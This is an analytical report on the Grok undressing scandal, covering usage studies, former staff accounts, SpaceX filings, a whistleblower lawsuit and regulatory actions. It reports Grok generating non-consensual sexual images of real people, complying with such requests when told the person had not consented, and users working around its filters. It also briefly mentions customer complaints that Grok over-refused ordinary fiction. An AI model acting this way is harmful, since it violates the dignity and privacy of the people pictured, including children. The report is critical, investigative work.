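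The cases came from 839 users. Most were responsible for one case each, but 170 repeat offenders accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active users alone accounted for a fifth. Moderators could therefore have prevented much of the abuse by suspending relatively few accounts.

About 81% of the targets appeared to be women. The largest groups were online content creators, celebrities and private individuals, each making up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the total. The 22.7% figure for private individuals is rough, because the model assigned people to the correct group only 52% of the time in a check. Fontana and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. Musk was among the most frequent targets the model could name.

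Most users asked Grok to make clothing more revealing, change an outfit or alter a pose, often in combination, rather than asking outright for a nude. A filter that checks only for sexual words or nudity will miss many of these changes. To catch them, a company has to check the photograph, the request and the finished picture together.

Later evidence consists of examples, without a rate. In April, NBC News found dozens of sexual images and videos of real people, many of them pop stars and actresses, that users had posted on X over the previous month. Grok had made them for people trying to get past the January restrictions.

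WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported that explicit images and videos of famous women were openly available on Grok's own website in June. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that they included pictures of a member of the US Congress. The pictures became unavailable after WIRED contacted the companies. Because they may have been months old, they are better evidence about moderation than about what Grok would still generate. Their availability suggests that the company was not closely checking what its own site hosted.

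In an August count, Resemble AI linked Grok to most of 821 deepfake attacks, according to Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*. Resemble AI has a commercial interest in the subject, and a total of attacks cannot show how often Grok complied or refused. In the latest test, in November 2026, Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results from Grok shortly before the state sued, according to Popular AI. That is an improvement on 45 out of 55, but a safeguard that works only some of the time is not enough for people whose photographs are online.

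### Why 65% and 3% do not form a trend

The studies measured different things, so the drop in their percentages from more than half to 3% over three months doesn't show that Grok's abuse rate fell.

| Study | Period | What the share is a share of | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | Men, women or children in revealing clothes, sexual positions or suggestive fluid | 65% |
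| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations with an image | A user's explicit request for an intimate image of a real person, which Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

An invented batch of 100 pictures can illustrate the effect of the definitions. In this batch, 30 pictures show real women whom strangers have edited into underwear, and 10 show imaginary women in underwear. Another 15 show men in swimwear, made by those men from their own photographs. Ten show fully dressed men in sexual poses, and 35 show cats and cars.

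The same pictures would give shares from 30% to 65%, depending on the definition used. Bouchaud's definition would give 55%, because it includes everyone in minimal attire. CCDH's would add the men in sexual poses and give 65%. The Times's definition covers only the women and would give 40%. A count limited to real people who had not consented would give 30%.

Different definitions probably can't explain the whole gap between 41% and 3%. But it is impossible to calculate how much they do explain, because nobody applied Fontana and colleagues' definition to the pictures from early January. Fontana and colleagues say they have no figures from before the restrictions and cannot tell whether the abuse rose or fell.

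The users also differed, because anyone on X could ask @grok for a picture in early January, but only subscribers could by February. The share of pictures that are abusive doesn't show how many there are. If Grok makes a million pictures and 3% are abusive, that is 30,000 abusive pictures, the same number as if it made 60,000 and half were abusive.

The best evidence that the restrictions worked is AI Forensics' pair of measurements, which applied the same standard to the same account before and after and found a fall from around half to under 10%. The total number of pictures fell too. The Times reported a significant drop once X limited the feature to paying users. In Bouchaud's data from December, at least a quarter of the posts that mentioned @grok asked for an image, while only 2.5% of Fontana and colleagues' conversations from February and March contained one. Requests are not the same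 as finished images, but a difference this large is consistent with a steep decline.

The January restrictions greatly reduced the abuse on X's public pages but didn't end it. They had much less effect on the private chatbot, which was still complying with most of Reuters' requests two weeks later. Nobody knows how many such pictures people made in private, before or after January. Some users may have moved from @grok to the website, where the abuse was harder to see and count.

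xAI achieved this reduction on X in a matter of days, without changing Grok's political outlook or giving up Spicy mode. It is a strong sign that the weakness was not an unavoidable part of an unfiltered chatbot.

### How Musk and xAI replied

Musk at first laughed at the pictures of undressed people, and he praised X's user growth while they were still appearing in large numbers, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. On 6 January, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that a four-day surge had brought the network its highest engagement ever, but he did not mention the images.

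On 3 January Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, which became the company's main defence. When X announced the second restriction, it said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. X did not answer Reuters' detailed questions in January, and xAI repeatedly replied to the reporters with "Legacy Media Lies".

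xAI acted on Musk's warning in July 2026, when it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. In November, after The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) and other outlets reported new lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon, X's safety team published a longer statement. It blamed people who had deliberately broken the terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and said that the company had acted promptly to tighten its protections.

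The users who asked for these pictures bear responsibility, but in the winter they seem to have had little need to get around Grok's safeguards. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough. Reuters reporters told Grok that the person had not consented, and it usually made the picture anyway. NBC News did find some users trying to get around the safeguards, but that was in the spring, when Grok had more of them.

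xAI also reports AI-generated CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the American tip line for such material. These reports could help the police find the people xAI wants prosecuted. But according to Harrison Dupré, the center has said that xAI almost always leaves out key information, which makes more than 90% of its reports useless.

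## February to July 2026: what staff, filings and customers revealed about the cause

Until February 2026, outsiders trying to explain Grok's weak safeguards could rely only on its behaviour and what xAI published. Over the next six months, evidence from inside the business came from former employees, a share offering, a lawsuit and a batch of customer complaints. This evidence includes documents, former employees' recollections and one side's case in court.

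### A push for "user active seconds"

For their Washington Post investigation, Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. They reported that xAI changed course in the spring of 2025, when Musk left his US government job and began spending long hours at the company.

Some weeks before his return, xAI asked the staff who help shape Grok's replies to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and violent material. It later had them ask job applicants whether they would be comfortable with explicit content. By the summer it had relaxed its rule that reviewers should skip sexual material. One person who worked on speech recognition said the team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations.

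Musk repeatedly promoted a measure called "user active seconds" in meetings, which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. A refusal often ends a conversation, so a team judged by this measure would tend to score slightly lower each time Grok refused a request, whether for a crude joke or a stalking plan. xAI's instructions for its AI companions also aimed to keep people talking. Ani, a flirtatious anime-style character, was to be extremely jealous and expect the user's "undivided adoration", and another companion was to bring up a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled.

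| What the Post reported | Basis |
|---|---|
| Staff waiver on sexual and violent material | Document, confirmed by two former employees |
| Instructions for Ani and other companions | Source code from Grok's website, which the Post verified |
| "User active seconds" | Recalled by two people |
| Relaxed rule on sexual training material | Recalled by two people |
| Repeated warnings from X's safety teams | Recalled by two people |
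| AI safety team of two or three for most of 2025 | Recalled by two people |
| Grok obeyed about 90% of "undress" requests from spring 2025 | One person's estimate |
| Downloads up 72% in January | Figures from the research firm Sensor Tower |

The warnings matter most for the undressing scandal. X's safety teams warned managers in meetings and messages that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and they struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI. The 90% estimate is a recollection by someone who worked on the image generator, not a measured answer rate. The problem was also public. In June 2025, a post on X about Grok complying with requests to undress women drew more than 27 million views, so xAI had about six months' notice before it opened photo editing to everyone on X.

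xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The xAI team dealt with dangers such as cyberweapons, so its size is better evidence about Grok's safeguards against catastrophe than about its treatment of photographs. A small group of senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving, when the riskiest feature was about to launch.

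Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same days of December, and the app climbed from dozens of places below ChatGPT into the top ten of Apple's free apps. Musk boasted about the rankings. The surge shows that the scandal did not drive customers away, at least at first. It does not show that people came for the undressing, because Grok was also in the news everywhere and Musk was promoting a new model. A rise in January also does not show what managers intended in December.

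After the scandal, xAI advertised for more safety staff. One new employee would build systems to detect abuse and threats to children, and a manager would handle requests from law enforcement.

### "Safety means censorship"

A few days later, two more former employees spoke anonymously to The Verge. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) quotes one as saying that Musk wanted a "more unhinged" model because, to him, "safety means censorship, in a sense". This is the most direct evidence for the branding explanation. A manager who thinks this way will see little difference between a filter on political opinions and one that blocks images undressing classmates, and may remove both for the same reason.

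The quotation is still one former employee's interpretation of what Musk was thinking, though Musk has said similar things in public. When Grok 3 came out in February 2025, he linked its looser guardrails to his goal of a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, according to Fortune (2025). That version had an "Unhinged Mode", which xAI designed to give offensive answers. The writer Ashley St. Clair told the Post that Musk often showed her messages in which he asked engineers to make Grok "more 'based'". She was in a custody dispute with Musk over their son, and Grok users had made degrading pictures of her, so she had reasons to be hostile. The request she described also concerned Grok's opinions and tone, and an engineer could carry it out without changing any rule on photographs.

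Field's other source blamed the turn towards sexual content partly on xAI letting its safety team go. He said this left almost no safety review beyond simple filters against material such as CSAM, and he called safety "a dead org". Musk's new organisation chart didn't mention a safety team. xAI often decided what to release in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. The same source said that engineers put changes straight into the live product and that, for a long time, nobody reviewed them. xAI's admission that someone had twice changed Grok's prompt without approval in 2025 makes that claim easier to believe.

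The second source's claim that there was "zero safety whatsoever" is overstated. xAI published test results and had filters for weapons requests, and Field's first source acknowledged the CSAM filters. The Verge's two sources may also be among the people who spoke to the Post, in which case the articles corroborate each other less than they appear to.

By mid-March, only two of xAI's twelve co-founders remained, and Musk had admitted that the company "wasn't built right" and said he was rebuilding it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain*). His admission was about xAI as a whole, so it supports the staff's account of disorder but doesn't establish whether disorder caused the weak safeguards.

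### What SpaceX told investors

On 20 May SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, filed the registration statement that American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, SpaceX named Grok's Spicy and Unhinged modes as sources of "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery".

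The law requires a company to disclose what might go wrong, as PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* pointed out, so the warning is only a limited admission. SpaceX also warned investors about space debris and the price of natural gas. The warning does show that SpaceX knew of the danger and continued to offer both modes. In March Musk had summed up the policy on pictures and videos as "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine". Film ratings are a poor guide here because raters judge how explicit a scene is and assume the actors consented.

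SpaceX also told investors that new laws might force it to restrict or drop "less constrained modes", and that its AI business could lose customers as a result. It admitted that it had few AI customers compared with some competitors, and that Grok had gone through periods of falling downloads. It also said that many of the steps to give xAI the controls and procedures of a larger company were incomplete.

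The accounts at the back show that Musk had a large personal incentive to grow xAI. In November 2025, a month before photo editing reached all of X, he received a pay award in twelve parts. Each part would give him shares worth 1% of xAI's value when that value passed a milestone. The lowest milestone was $213 billion, so the first part would have been worth about $2.1 billion. The award had other conditions, and the company cancelled it in March 2026. Musk already owned much of xAI and would have gained from its growth anyway, so the award probably added little to his motives. Still, it is better documented than "user active seconds", which is known only from two people's recollections.

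The filing also gave the first hint of what the scandal might cost. As of December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses, Zeff and Dave (2026) reported in *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Only part of this related to complaints about Grok's sexualised images. In August the company put its probable losses at $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). The lawsuits it described then also included disputes over privacy and patents (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*), so neither total is the cost of the undressing scandal alone.

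### The lawsuit that blames Jimmy Ba

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who is suing the company, puts most of the blame on his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rather than on Musk. In the complaint that his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed on 9 June, Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 for pressing it to take safety seriously. According to Kim, Ba called AI safety "useless", said that "AI will kill us all anyway", and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed badly.

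Kim says he complained about the shortage of safety staff in December 2024, after the release of Grok's image model. The following month he warned that Grok might help people make bombs or biological weapons. In July 2025 he proposed stricter tests for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. He alleges that in August Ba misdescribed a programming model to avoid tests that European law required, until Musk stepped in. This appears to be the model that xAI released that month with a dishonesty rate far above the company's own limit. xAI published that result, so someone tested the model, but its release fits the attitude Kim attributes to Ba.

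In this account, Musk wanted xAI to obey the law and test its models properly. Kim says he briefed Musk on 12 September, and that Musk complained that Ba could not name any standard the company used to evaluate its models. Ba fired Kim three days later. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, joined the meeting by phone and objected. Kim wrote to Musk that night to ask for his job back but received no reply. He says most of the safety team left afterwards.

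These are allegations, and the contrast between Musk and Ba helps Kim's case. If Kim's complaints exposed Ba for ignoring Musk's orders, Ba had a personal motive to get rid of him. Kim's complaint is not entirely favorable to Musk, though. To explain Grok's posts of July 2025, Kim points to Musk's stated goal of having the models reject anything Musk saw as "woke".

Kim's account and The Verge's may both be largely true, because they concern different kinds of safety. Kim worked mainly on weapons and bias, and he left three months before the undressing began. The Verge's sources described sexual content and a deliberately "unhinged" chatbot. Musk could want Grok to refuse to help with anthrax and still consider limits on rude or sexual material censorship. In his 2023 launch promises, he likewise made a commitment about catastrophe but said almost nothing about harm to individuals.

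Even if Kim is right about Ba, Musk was in charge. Musk had heard Kim's concerns and, by Kim's account, doubted Ba's competence, yet he left Ba with the power to fire Kim. Ba quit in February 2026, so his views can't explain anything xAI has done since.

### Customers who paid for fewer limits

The report that Bell covered in June put sexual uses at "well over half" of Grok's traffic, which suggests how much xAI might lose by tightening its rules. The figure measures traffic rather than users or revenue, so someone who makes fifty videos in an evening counts for far more than someone who asks one question about tax. It also doesn't separate legal sexual material from abuse. Still, a company with this pattern of use can't treat sexual content as a minor feature.

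Some of these customers have complained about new limits to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection. The agency told Novak that it had 873 complaints mentioning Grok and released 153. Many were about trouble cancelling a subscription or caps on use, but others accused xAI of censorship, and the phrase "bait and switch" came up often.

A Minnesota subscriber who had accepted a discounted offer of three months for $30 complained that Grok began blocking nearly every video they requested in May 2026. When the subscriber retried pictures and prompts that had worked in earlier weeks, Grok blocked them every time. The complaint doesn't describe the pictures, so the new filter may have been stopping abuse or blocking harmless requests.

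A New Jersey user had a stronger case. Grok had helped with fiction since December but now refused to write scenes in which a character planned a kidnapping, and lectured the user on morality. If the account is accurate, this is over-refusal, which xAI had promised to avoid. A Texan wanted "100% uncensored" deepfakes and said in the same sentence that they never wanted to abuse anything. Those two wishes are hard to reconcile, because deepfakes usually show real people.

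Most chatbot companies never advertised a lack of safeguards, so they can add one without breaking a promise. xAI sold subscriptions to people who understood "uncensored" or "spicy" as a description of the product. When it later blocks a type of picture, these customers see that they are paying the same price for less, and they can point to old pictures as proof. The company then has to choose whether to avoid refunds and cancellations or protect strangers who pay it nothing.

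xAI made this worse by leaving its promise vague. Had it advertised sexual pictures of imaginary adults only, and never of real people, then enforcing the rule would have kept the promise.

Novak could not verify the complaints, and satisfied customers rarely write to a regulator, so the file cannot show how many subscribers object to moderation. One person complained instead of too little moderation, alleging that Grok had produced, unprompted, pictures of a child being harmed and of the user naked.

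### Why legal sexual images make abusive ones harder to catch

A company that bans all sexual images only has to decide whether each picture is sexual, while one that permits some must also decide whether the person is real, whether she agreed and whether she is an adult. It often cannot tell from the picture alone, because a photograph of a consenting adult and a fake of a colleague may look the same.

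Suppose a service makes 500,000 sexual pictures a day, and 5,000 of them show real people who have not consented. Its filter catches 90% of the abusive pictures and wrongly blocks 5% of the legal ones. These numbers are invented, but a filter this accurate would be fairly good.

Abusive pictures blocked: 90% × 5,000 = 4,500

Legal pictures blocked: 5% × 495,000 = 24,750

Legal pictures make up about 85% of what the filter blocks, because there are so many more of them. Customers therefore notice the filter mainly when it blocks a legal picture by mistake, and they complain. The easiest way to satisfy them is to loosen the filter, which lets through more abusive pictures than the 500 a day that already get past it. A company that bans sexual images can make its filter as strict as it likes, because it meant to block those 24,750 legal pictures anyway.

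Allowing sexual material also changes what the model can do. While xAI's reviewers skipped such material, they limited Grok's ability to produce it. Once they trained Grok on it, the model could make nude pictures of imaginary women, and users could apply the same ability to photographs of real women. xAI then depended more heavily on refusals and filters.

This difficulty excuses only part of what happened on X. When a user asks Grok to alter a photograph, the company has the original, so it could have refused to make any uploaded picture of a person more revealing, without judging consent. Such a rule would have blocked some harmless edits, including people's edits to pictures of themselves, but it would have stopped most of the undressing.

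### Weighing the three causes

Understaffing explains a good deal. Two or three people cannot test every new feature, and a company with too few safety staff and no clear lines between teams is likely to miss safety reports and leave warnings unanswered. But xAI chose to be short of safety staff. According to SpaceX's accounts, xAI borrowed $5 billion in June 2025 alone, and Kim says its workforce grew from about thirty people to thousands, most of whom seem to have worked on training data. It had people label nude images and train Grok on sexual conversations. xAI was slow to act on the abuse on X more because it was unwilling than because it lacked staff. When governments objected in January, it reduced the abuse within days, before any new recruits could have made much difference.

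The timing counts against branding as the main cause. Musk had sold Grok as the answer to "woke" AI since November 2023, yet for well over a year xAI told reviewers to avoid sexual material. The limits on sexual content loosened soon after Musk returned to the office in the spring of 2025 and demanded more use of the product, while the slogan stayed the same.

Musk's return makes this comparison harder to interpret because he brought his opinions as well as his targets. If he does regard safety as censorship, his presence could have loosened the safeguards even without pressure to grow. But only one anonymous source directly says he holds that view, while the evidence for growth pressure comes from several people, the companions' instructions and SpaceX's own warnings to investors.

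Growth pressure is therefore the best-supported cause of the weak safeguards on sexual images, but it is not sufficient. OpenAI, Google and Meta also want more users, and their chatbots refused the requests that Grok fulfilled for Reuters reporters. xAI was further behind, so it had more reason to take risks. Its brand also made this risk easier to take, because a company that already mocked its rivals' caution had less reputation to lose by offering what they would not. The brand later made it harder to impose limits, because subscribers saw them as a breach of contract.

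The weakness of the weapons safeguards may have a somewhat different cause. Helping someone with anthrax attracts few subscribers, so wanting more users is a weak reason to neglect that danger. Kim describes a race to build the most capable model, in which tests caused delay, and both of The Verge's sources said xAI was preoccupied with catching up. If that race was the obstacle, xAI could strengthen its refusals on weapons without giving up its slogan or much of its traffic.

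## 2026: what regulators, courts and government buyers demanded

If xAI neglected its image safeguards mainly to gain users, governments could change its behaviour by making weak safeguards unprofitable. Fifteen groups called for an investigation of Grok's image generator on 15 August 2025, before the scandal began, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). The generator was then in a separate app that made it harder to use photographs of real people. When the federation wrote again on 5 January 2026, users could tag @grok under a stranger's photograph.

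This time, Malaysia and Indonesia quickly announced temporary bans, and other governments opened or widened investigations, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

| Action | Legal basis | Conduct it targets | Remedy | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Adding Grok to X without assessing and reducing the risks | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Open since 26 January, with no outcome |
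| Ofcom (Britain) | Online Safety Act 2023 | Spread of illegal images on X | Fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Open since 12 January; narrowed on 14 October |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Federal privacy law | Using personal information without valid consent | Recommendations, which a court can turn into orders | Preliminary findings issued in June |
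| California's attorney general | State law on sexual images and unfair business practices | Making and distributing NCII and CSAM | Demand to stop, with the threat of a lawsuit | Investigation announced in January |
| 35 US attorneys general | A joint letter with no legal force of its own | Making and hosting NCII and CSAM | Removal, action against users, control over editing | Sent in January; two signatories sued in November |
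| Take It Down Act (US) | Federal criminal and consumer law | Publishing NCII, or failing to remove it | Prison for publishers; penalties for platforms | Removal duty in force since May |
| Virginia and Oregon | State consumer-protection law | Weak safeguards and false assurances of safety | Injunctions, penalties, surrender of profits | Filed on 23 November |

### Europe: risks that X never assessed

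The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes an investigation into whether X did this for Grok, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok's features.

None of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item", according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). After studying the legal and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. X might argue that Grok is a separate product, but that seems hard to defend for @grok,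 which posts pictures in X's own threads.

More than ten months after opening the case, the Commission had not reached a result. Such a wait is normal under the Digital Services Act, though long for the victims. The Commission's proceedings against Meta over scam advertisements began in April 2024, and it announced preliminary findings only on 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

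A new EU rule fits Grok more closely. Since 2 December, the AI Act has banned "nudification" systems. The ban covers systems sold to make non-consensual sexual images or CSAM, or sold "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent this, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, Euronews (2026) reported.

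The wording about safety measures matters most for general chatbots. xAI never sold Grok as a tool for making fake nude pictures of classmates, so a ban based only on a system's intended purpose would probably not have covered it. People who use such systems, by contrast, break the rule only if they intend to make the forbidden material, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. A company could still offer erotic pictures of imaginary adults, and a chatbot with any politics, if it took reasonable steps to protect real people.

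Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are better than vigorous enforcement of the old ones. The DSA case depends on a long argument about what X should have foreseen, whereas the new ban directly addresses whether the safeguards exist. But the ban came into force eleven months after the flood of images, and it will help only if it is enforced.

### Britain: a law that covers X better than Grok

*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, began with concerns about illegal images and children's access to pornography. During the investigation, Ofcom discovered that accounts that had not proved their age could see some of the pornography behind X's age checks. X fixed this immediately. In October Ofcom set aside the part about children's access without making findings, so it could concentrate on illegal content.

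Ofcom has to show that X failed to assess the risk of illegal images, to take proportionate steps against them, or to remove them swiftly. If Ofcom provisionally finds a breach, X can respond before the final decision. In the most serious cases a court can order internet providers to block a site, though Ofcom (2026) said in February that it would seldom ask for this because of the effect on freedom of expression.

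Ofcom also said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, which went on sexualising the Reuters reporters' photographs after @grok had become stricter. It explained that the Online Safety Act covers what users share with one another and what they find through search. A picture that a chatbot makes in a private conversation without searching the web is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic, in which case the company must check users' ages. This large gap in Ofcom's powers means a company could satisfy the law by moving the abuse out of public view.

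Other British measures fill part of the gap. The country's data-protection regulator is investigating X and xAI, including whether they built in safeguards against harmful images made from personal data. Since 6 February it has been a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent or to ask for one. That law holds the user responsible regardless of where the image appears.

French prosecutors have gone further than either regulator. In February 2026 they searched X's Paris offices in a criminal investigation that covers sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and Holocaust denial in Grok's output. Holocaust denial is a crime in France. The investigation is one of the few actions against Grok that clearly cover a statement of opinion as well as misuse. People who think the French law on Holocaust denial is too restrictive can still support the rest of the case.

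### North America before the November lawsuits

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, treated the pictures as a matter of personal data. Under Canadian privacy law, a company generally needs valid consent to collect, use or disclose someone's personal information, which includes a photograph of their face. The case therefore centres on the person pictured, whether or not she has ever used Grok. The commissioner's powers are limited, because he cannot impose a fine himself.

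The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including computer-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a duty the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The Act does not require chatbots to refuse to make these images. It also defines intimate images by nudity and sexual acts, so many of the bikini pictures that @grok made in January would not be covered.

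State officials relied on other laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI in mid-January and soon after demanded that it stop making and distributing the images. In its November coverage of the Virginia and Oregon suits, The Record mentioned no Californian action other than the investigation.

Attorneys general from 35 states and territories, including the District of Columbia, also wrote to xAI in January. They wanted it to remove existing images, act against the users responsible and let everyone on X decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the Attorney General for the District of Columbia's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. That last change would have blocked the way most strangers' photographs reached @grok, though a user could still have saved a picture and uploaded it again.

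In their letter, the attorneys general accused xAI of making permissiveness a selling point. The Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI* quotes them as writing that the ability to create such images "appears to be a feature, not a bug". They accepted that xAI's recent measures seemed to have reduced the volume of these images. xAI had also met some of them to explain its efforts, according to *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, but they were not satisfied that the problem was over.

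### The case that weak safeguards were "a feature"

On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon, which had both signed the letter, made its accusation in lawsuits against SpaceX, X and the subsidiary that develops Grok. The suits in effect allege bundling. "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," wrote Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones. He alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards and advertised a mode built for nudity to bring a lagging product to tens of millions of new users.

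Virginia uses Grok's marketing as evidence of what xAI knew. xAI promised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" and have a "rebellious streak", and Virginia treats the second phrase as a sign that executives knew Grok could produce non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. That inference is weak, because xAI first used both phrases in November 2023, nine months before Grok could generate images, and "rebellious streak" most naturally means irreverence. The advertising for Spicy mode is much better evidence because it was directly about sexual images.

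The instructions that xAI gave the model are even better evidence. Virginia quotes published system prompts that told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone under age. Both lines have innocent reasons, since adults often call one another girls and a model instructed to treat every user with suspicion will refuse many harmless requests. But they are reckless in a product that sexualises uploaded photographs, where a wrong guess about age produces child abuse material.

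Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, alleges that Grok lacked adequate pre-release testing by people trying to break it, filters on requests and finished pictures, outside evaluation, and monitoring of users' workarounds (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). Both states cite the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of about 3 million sexualised images. Nearly 30% of the pictures of children that the center had identified were still public a week or more later.

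Oregon also cites reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X sent to the American tip line. These rose 88%, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January. So large an increase in the month of the scandal suggests a link to Grok, but the totals can't be used as a count of the pictures Grok made, because reports also rise when a company looks harder and X's reports include material unrelated to Grok.

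The companies had also told people that they were safe. X, for example, claimed "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. Virginia calls X's January statements about restricting @grok false, deceptive or misleading, because users could still make non-consensual sexual images in Grok's app and on its website. The statements may have been largely accurate about @grok, given how far the share of revealing pictures fell there. Whether they misled people depends on whether an ordinary reader would have thought they applied to all of Grok.

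The two states' account of the motive fits the growth explanation better than the branding one. Virginia alleges that Musk led a decision to build a strategy on sexual content that would set Grok apart and make money. It also alleges that limiting image generation to subscribers in January "simply made that generation profitable". Neither state needs to prove that anti-woke politics was a cause. Both suits draw heavily on journalists' investigations, so their evidence on motive is not independent of the reporting described earlier. If the cases get far enough that each side must hand over documents, internal messages could settle questions that former employees' recollections cannot.

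### Why the states used consumer-protection law

Virginia and Oregon treated fake nudes as a matter of misleading advertising, using laws that let an attorney general sue a business for deceiving the public. Baltimore had done the same in March, when it sued X, xAI and SpaceX under a city ordinance, seeking civil penalties and an injunction.

Suing over a company's own promises has practical advantages. No federal law lists the safeguards that a chatbot must have, so a state can't win just by showing that one was missing. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and companies may argue that it also covers pictures their own AI makes at a user's request. A claim about the company's promises avoids much of that argument. It also raises fewer free-speech problems, because the US Constitution gives little protection to false advertising. The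 state also doesn't have to find each victim and persuade her to testify.

Oregon also makes broader claims under its Unlawful Trade Practices Act. It accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety, failing to disclose known risks and engaging in "unconscionable", or grossly unfair, practices. The last claim is important because if courts punished only broken assurances, the easiest response would be to stop giving assurances and leave the safeguards as they were.

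The "unfiltered" marketing also helps both sides. The states can use it to show that the companies wanted a permissive product, and the defence can use it to answer the charge of deception, since customers who bought a "spicy" chatbot can hardly have expected a restrained one. The states' best reply is that "spicy" implies nothing about real people, while "zero tolerance" implies a good deal about protections for children.

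Another difficulty is who counts as a consumer. The Attorney General of Virginia's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* describes the suit as seeking justice for millions of Virginians with X accounts who believed that their images would be safe there. That description covers many of the people in the photographs, but not a woman who never joined X and whose former boyfriend uploaded her picture. An injunction would protect her too, but a penalty based on misled customers would not reflect what happened to her.

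Virginia asks for $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number of violations to be proved at trial. The total depends almost entirely on how the court counts them. Ten misleading statements would cost $25,000, a trivial sum for SpaceX, while one violation for each of a million account holders would cost $2.5 billion. The states also want the companies to give up their illegal profits. That remedy fits the alleged motive well because it removes the financial reason for leaving out a safeguard.

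None of the published demands concern Grok's views on immigration, gender or any politician, but they could affect legal adult content. Virginia compares Grok with developers that block all sexualised images in order to prevent non-consensual ones. An order modelled on those companies would also end Spicy mode for images of imaginary adults. A narrower order could forbid sexual edits of real people and require effective age checks.

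### The victims' suits and the company's defence

People whose photographs Grok altered have also sued, including through proposed class actions, in which a few named victims sue on behalf of many. Three Tennessee teenagers filed one in March 2026. These suits focus on the people harmed rather than on customers, and damages would go to the victims instead of to a state. To proceed as a class, the plaintiffs must convince a judge that the victims' situations are similar enough to try together, which may be hard when the pictures, users and versions of Grok all differ.

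The allegations in private suits go beyond missing filters. Vergnolle links to an accusation that xAI trained its model on child sexual abuse material, and to an amended complaint over its alleged failure to adopt "industry-standard guardrails". The training accusation is unproven, but it is the more serious of the two because, if true, the company itself used abuse images.

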